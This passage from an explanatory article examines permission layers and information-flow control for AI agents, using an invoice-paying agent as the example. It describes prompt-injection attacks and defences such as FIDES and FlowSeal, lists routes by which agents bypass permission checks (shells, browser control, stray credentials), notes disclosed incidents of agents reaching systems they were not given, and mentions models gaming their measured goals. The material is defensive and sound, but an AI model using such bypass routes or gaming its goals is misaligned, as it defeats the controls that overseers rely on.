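Because the bank and the ERP system are separate, the software can't cancel all the changes together, as it could within one database. Each completed step needs its own reversing action, which programmers call compensation. This works well for the reservation and the lock, but the company can't reverse a completed bank transfer itself. It has to ask the supplier to return the money, and the supplier may refuse.

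INV-318 should stay locked, like the reservation, until the bank confirms whether step 3 succeeded. If someone unlocks the invoice before then, another agent may pay it again.

Compensation needs its own permissions because the agent has just lost its access. A conventional workflow can make the repairs under a separate account that may only reverse or complete the recorded steps of this payment. Leaving the repair to the model would be unreliable. In Santos-Grueiro's service tests, five models each faced 42 interruptions that they could have resolved by permitted means, such as renewing an outdated fact. Each model resolved between 9 and 30 of them, although one model's result was lower because the model provider refused some requests.

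The company can avoid some of these repairs by setting a safe stopping point just before step 3, the last moment at which a payment may stop. If the clerk has only changed departments, the agent stops before that point. If it has already sent the money, it keeps permission to record INV-318 as paid. This permission should work once and expire within minutes. If the company suspects that someone has manipulated the agent, it should withdraw all of the agent's access immediately and let the workflow or an employee complete the record.

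It is probably most dependable to give the agent a single call that starts the workflow for paying the invoice. The workflow then carries out all four steps under its own identity, so revoking the agent's token can't interrupt them partway. Its authority check has to come immediately before step 3, or the payment would go ahead after the revocation, like the one in the 10:30 queue.

Zhu and Wang exclude rollback and compensation from their procedure, and CommitGate's guarantee doesn't cover recovery either. The company therefore has to test recovery itself. For example, it could use a test system to revoke the agent's access after each of the four steps and compare the bank's records with the ERP system's.

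## What can a permission layer not prevent?

The invoice agent can pay the same bill twice even if every tool call passes through the permission layer, every rule is correct and every revocation takes effect immediately.

Supplier 1047 sends INV-318, a €4,200 bill for maintenance work. Two weeks later, the supplier's new billing software sends the same bill again under the number 2026-0318. The purchase order covers maintenance for the whole year, so both invoices match it, and the ERP system now has two records with an open balance of €4,200 each. The agent pays both. The supplier, account and amount are correct each time, and the total of €8,400 is well within the daily limit. The idempotency keys don't block the second payment because the two invoices have different numbers.

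The company could hold any invoice with the same supplier, amount and purchase order as an earlier one. That rule would catch this duplicate, but it would also hold genuine monthly charges. The company can also only write rules against mistakes that somebody has thought of.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report that an agent made a questionable decision without breaking any rule. A user asked the agent, which was working in a simulated bank, to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that checks like theirs can replace human approval for defending against attacks, but not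 for guarding against hallucinations or misunderstood requests.

### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

An agent that may read customer records and send e-mail can send customer records by e-mail, and a rule that checks each call separately allows both steps. The company can keep a running total of payments, but it has no equivalent for information. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, e-mails and contacts to infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals on its own. They rate every existing type of mechanism as at best partly effective at limiting such combinations.

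Information-flow control addresses part of the problem by attaching labels to data and checking them before each call. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

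readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The result is untrusted if either part is untrusted. FIDES then applies two main rules, alone or in combination depending on the tool:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(data).

Suppose sales and finance may read a customer record, while finance and legal may read a note about a dispute. The agent may send a summary of both to finance, but the layer blocks it from sending the summary to sales or to a supplier.

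### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planner

These rules alone would stop most useful work. Once the invoice agent has read a supplier's e-mail, its whole context counts as untrusted and it can no longer pay anything. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If a user asks for a summary of three e-mails to go to a colleague, the process is:

1. FIDES fetches the e-mails, stores their text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
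2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and writes a summary. FIDES stores this in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the name of that variable, and FIDES inserts the summary.

An instruction hidden in an e-mail can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the e-mail. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to return an empty one.

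Some tasks depend on what the text contains. To check whether an e-mail requests a meeting, the planning model can call the second model, which returns yes or no. The e-mail's author can then influence the plan only through that one-bit answer, which cannot carry an instruction.

### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the rules on, but the researchers inspected these and rejected them.

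The zero also reflects how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will choose.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
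| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The drop in banking is the most relevant to the invoice company. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A stronger model helped. With the same rules, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, though both models are now old.

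Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, later measured how often agents need human approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8. FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Prudentia, a new version that gives the model the labels and rules so it can plan around them, completed 59.1% without approval.

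Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. A user who vouches for an e-mail with ten to-do items answers one prompt instead of ten. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in that e-mail, the agent will trust that instruction. The comparison assumes that users stop every malicious call, but real users may not.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested information-flow control against outsiders who try to talk an agent into revealing private records. Their system, FlowSeal, checks every outgoing message or shared document. It limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the private items, while the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leaks from one kind of attack from 34.7% to zero. FlowSeal still uses a model to compare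 the outgoing text with the protected records, but that model runs separately and doesn't read the conversation.

### What labels miss

Labels follow data that the agent copies or summarises, but information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the agent e-mails a supplier only when a confidential credit report is bad, the e-mail reveals the result without quoting the report. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every outward action once the agent has read anything confidential.

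*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed more than half of 40 test cases of this indirect kind and raised false alarms in about two-thirds of 140 cases where no data had flowed. The paper presents a competing system, so these results need independent confirmation.

False alarms are common because a cautious system gives each call the labels of everything the model has read, including text that had no effect on the call. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and estimates which inputs influenced a call, so the system can drop the other labels. With these narrower labels, a rule like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls in *Sightline*'s test. But the estimate can be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that labels are supposed to provide.

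Existing tracking methods also slow agents down enough to limit their use where quick responses matter, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) advise more caution about research on runtime enforcement and information flow than about better-established topics, because more of it, including the FIDES paper, had not passed peer review.

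### Routes around the layer

Everything so far assumes that the layer receives the call. Three common arrangements undermine that assumption:

- **A general shell.** A payment tool accepts four arguments, but a shell accepts any command. Permission to use it amounts to permission for everything the agent's account can do on that machine. If the agent installs a new program, it also gains whatever that program can do.
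- **Browser control.** An agent that uses the clerk's logged-in browser can reach every site the clerk can, including the bank's. The gateway in front of the payment tool never receives those requests.
- **Credentials within reach.** A key in a settings file or an old e-mail lets the agent call a service directly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents reached systems they had not been given.

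Surapani and colleagues conclude that only a check in the target service can guarantee that a call is refused if it bypasses the agent's own software. Keeping keys out of the agent's reach also helps, but it blocks only the routes the company knows about.

### Why the rules are hard to write

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that uses GitLab, a system for managing software projects. A user asks the agent to leave a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is finished. The right policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. No administrator could have written this policy beforehand, because it depends on the request.

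The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but its context already contains text written by strangers. Clearing the context before working out the new policy is safe but discards useful information. A good summary may also need to include another issue that this one depends on, which a strict policy written at the start would not cover.

If a model writes the policy, the same kind of system that needs limits is setting them, which Surapani and colleagues call a circularity. They suggest user confirmation and prepared templates for common tasks. Templates would suit the invoice agent, whose requests vary little, but not a general office assistant.

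Rules that apply to every task avoid this problem but are less precise. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on recorded agent runs in which such rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The records lacked timestamps and usually didn't show what a person had approved, so the software couldn't tell approved actions from unapproved ones.

### Agents that operate screens

When an agent works through a screen, permission rules can check only its clicks, and the data it reads is harder to label. A typed tool can return a bank account from the ERP record in one field and a supplier's message in another, so software can label each separately. A screenshot combines them in one image. Shah and Kathrotia explain that software must either match each part of the image to information from the browser or operating system, or treat the whole screen as untrusted. Mistakes are also difficult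 to reverse because an agent can't take back a form submitted on a live website.

Kolluri and colleagues show that labels can work in a browser under favourable conditions. On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. No attack diverted Prudentia, an agent that uses labels. It hid text written by other users but left the sites' own buttons visible, and it needed no approvals.

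The user asked the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the hidden text, but an invoice agent has to read what suppliers write. The method also relies on a description of the page's structure, which some desktop programs don't provide.

### What a fair test would measure

A layer that refuses every call blocks every attack, so a test that counts only blocked attacks would give it a perfect score. For the invoice agent, the wider criteria that Surapani and colleagues recommend might look like this:

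| Measure | What the company could record |
|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Share of correct payments that the layer stops |
| Delay | Extra time per payment, including the wait for an approver |
| Burden on users | Approvals per completed invoice, and hours spent writing rules |
| Fit with identity systems | Whether the layer uses existing logins and roles, and whether the ERP log still identifies the clerk |
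| Damage within reach | The worst thing a misled agent could still do |

How well a permission layer fits with identity systems can affect security as well as convenience. If the layer keeps its own list of users, someone has to update it whenever a clerk changes departments, and if they forget, the old permissions stay in place.

Comparisons between systems need care as well. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to strict systems. If a protected agent needed approval for a call, the test counted the task as a failure, while the unprotected agent could make the same call freely. They propose giving every agent the same allowance:

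TCR@k = share of tasks completed with at most k approvals per task

TCR stands for task completion rate. At k = 0, the agent works alone. A company that can spare one approval per invoice should compare products at k = 1.

### How much to rely on permissions

Permissions can't make an agent's decisions correct, and some failures come from the model's own goals. Surapani and colleagues note that training can produce a model that meets its measured goal while defeating the intended one, which no credential check would detect. For example, an agent trained to clear the invoice queue might match doubtful invoices too readily without exceeding its permissions. Better models are the more direct remedy, and models are improving. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt injection failures as a production model from four months earlier.

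Surapani and colleagues nevertheless treat the gap between measured and intended goals as a reason to put the limits outside the model. Tests by Shim and colleagues support this approach. An earlier defence, which gave the model detailed instructions on when to ask for consent, leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks its developers had found, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones. The instructions worked only if the model identified a request for private information. FlowSeal's check runs on every outgoing call, whether or not the model detects anything unusual.

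That independence makes permissions the most dependable part of the system for limiting damage. A €5,000 limit applies equally to a careful model, a careless one and one following a forged invoice, as long as the payment has to pass through the check. The company still needs its ordinary accounting controls for payments within the limit. The permission layer would have refused a single payment above €5,000, but finding the extra €4,200 from the duplicate maintenance bill requires comparing the company's records with the supplier's account statement.
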